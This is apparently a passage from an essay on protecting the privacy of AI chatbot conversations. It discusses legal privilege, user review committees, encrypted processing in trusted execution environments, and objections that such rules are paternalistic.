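Roth and Wexler think courts can protect some chats without inventing a new privilege. Attorney-client privilege already covers conversations with a helper who is necessary for the client to get legal help, such as an interpreter for a client who speaks little English, even if the client chose the helper. The same test could protect a chat in which someone organises the facts before meeting their lawyer. In two other cases in 2026, *Warner v. Gilbarco* and *Morgan v. V2X*, courts protected the AI-assisted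 work of people who were representing themselves. These protections don't help a user who only wants to know about their medication.

Legal privilege alone limits courts' access to chats but leaves the company free to use them. The International Center for Law & Economics finds it hard to justify keeping chats from a court while the company examines them for training or advertising.

Robbins would prefer laws that require confidentiality in sensitive contexts, with short storage periods, limits on reuse, independent audits and opt-in for training on sensitive conversations. Judges could still order disclosure when they had good reason. For the user who has been drinking, such laws come closer to version C than a privilege does. But to treat sensitive chats differently, a company would have to scan every chat to find them. Applying the same rules to all chats would avoid the scanning.

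### Outside review

McCoy and colleagues cite Cohen and Mello's proposal for hospitals that share patients' data with companies. A committee would review each request, and patients would hold at least half the seats. An AI company could set up a similar committee of users and outside experts. The committee could ask why staff need identifiable chats about addiction and refuse permission if the answer was poor, which no individual user can do.

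The obvious objection is that the committee would depend on the company for information and probably funding. If the company decided which uses of data to submit for review, the committee could also miss much of what matters. McCoy and colleagues accept that self-regulation is inadequate, but they still think internal review is worth having because regulators can't watch every decision a company makes.

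In the United States, this kind of review is still largely voluntary for companies that use their own customers' data. EPIC's summary of the People-First Chatbot Act mentions monthly assessments of chatbot risks, but no outside committee that could refuse a use of data.

### Processing the company can't read

A company can't train on a chat, or give it to a court, if it never has access to the text. The most direct way to achieve this is to run the model on the user's own phone or computer. The largest models need more computing power than that, so the alternative is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a server that protects data during processing. It works roughly like this:

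1. The user's device checks that the server is running the expected software, then encrypts the message.
2. Only software inside the isolated environment can decrypt it.
3. The model produces an answer there, and the software encrypts the answer before sending it back.
4. The environment erases the message.

Knodel and colleagues set similar conditions for AI features in encrypted messaging. Companies should process messages on the user's device where possible. If they use a server, nobody else should be able to see the content, and the system should use it only to fulfil that user's requests. Knodel and colleagues consider training a shared model on the messages incompatible with encryption. By early 2025, Apple and Samsung had launched AI features that could process encrypted messages on people's devices. Providers of the major chatbots, by contrast, can generally read users' text, since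 they offer human review of it.

The protection is incomplete. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that someone may still get a copy of the text from the user's device, and that the text can leave the protected environment when an assistant saves a memory or uses an outside service. A company could also weaken the system later.

The main objection is safety. A company that can't read chats will find it harder to discover that its assistant gives dangerous advice about alcohol and medication, or that someone is using it to plan an attack. Software inside the protected environment could look for warning signs, but alerting staff would reveal some of the conversation. Companies would also lose chats as training material, which may be one reason few of them will do this without pressure.

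### Is it paternalistic to go beyond notice?

Someone could object that these proposals treat adults like children. People who prefer a free assistant to a private one should be able to choose it. Informed consent replaced the idea that the doctor knows best, so it would be odd to use research on consent to take decisions away from people. Even a patient who refuses surgery because of a simple factual mistake keeps the right to refuse.

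The objection has little force against opt-in or a privilege, because people can still contribute their chats under opt-in and can generally waive a privilege. A company has to choose some default, and opt-in doesn't override a user's decision if the user never made one. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford entry quotes, thought the state could prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct was "substantially nonvoluntary". On this view, protecting users from practices they don't know about is easier to justify than protecting them from practices they have chosen.

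Bans on selling health data from chats are harder to defend because they take an option away from users who understand the sale and want a discount in return. One reply is that removing an option can make people freer. The Stanford entry describes Velleman's argument that closing off voluntary euthanasia could free patients from family pressure to choose it. Similarly, if companies couldn't offer discounts for the right to sell health chats, nobody would have to pay extra to keep theirs private. This is plausible for someone who can barely afford the private version, but less so for someone who can easily afford it and still prefers the discount.

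Another reply is that chats often concern other people. A rule that protects the user's wife and colleague is not paternalistic, because paternalism means limiting someone for their own good. McCoy and colleagues take a similar view. They would not let people agree to data practices that exploit or discriminate against others, but they would let people decide for themselves within the range of acceptable practices.

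Medical research is sometimes more paternalistic than this, because a review board can reject a study that well-informed volunteers would gladly join. But trials can kill people, and a company's data practices rarely carry a risk that large, so the precedent only weakly supports banning data uses that people understand and accept. One user whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed hoped that their own conversations about mental health would improve the AI. An opt-in rule would let this person contribute, while a ban on training with such conversations would not.
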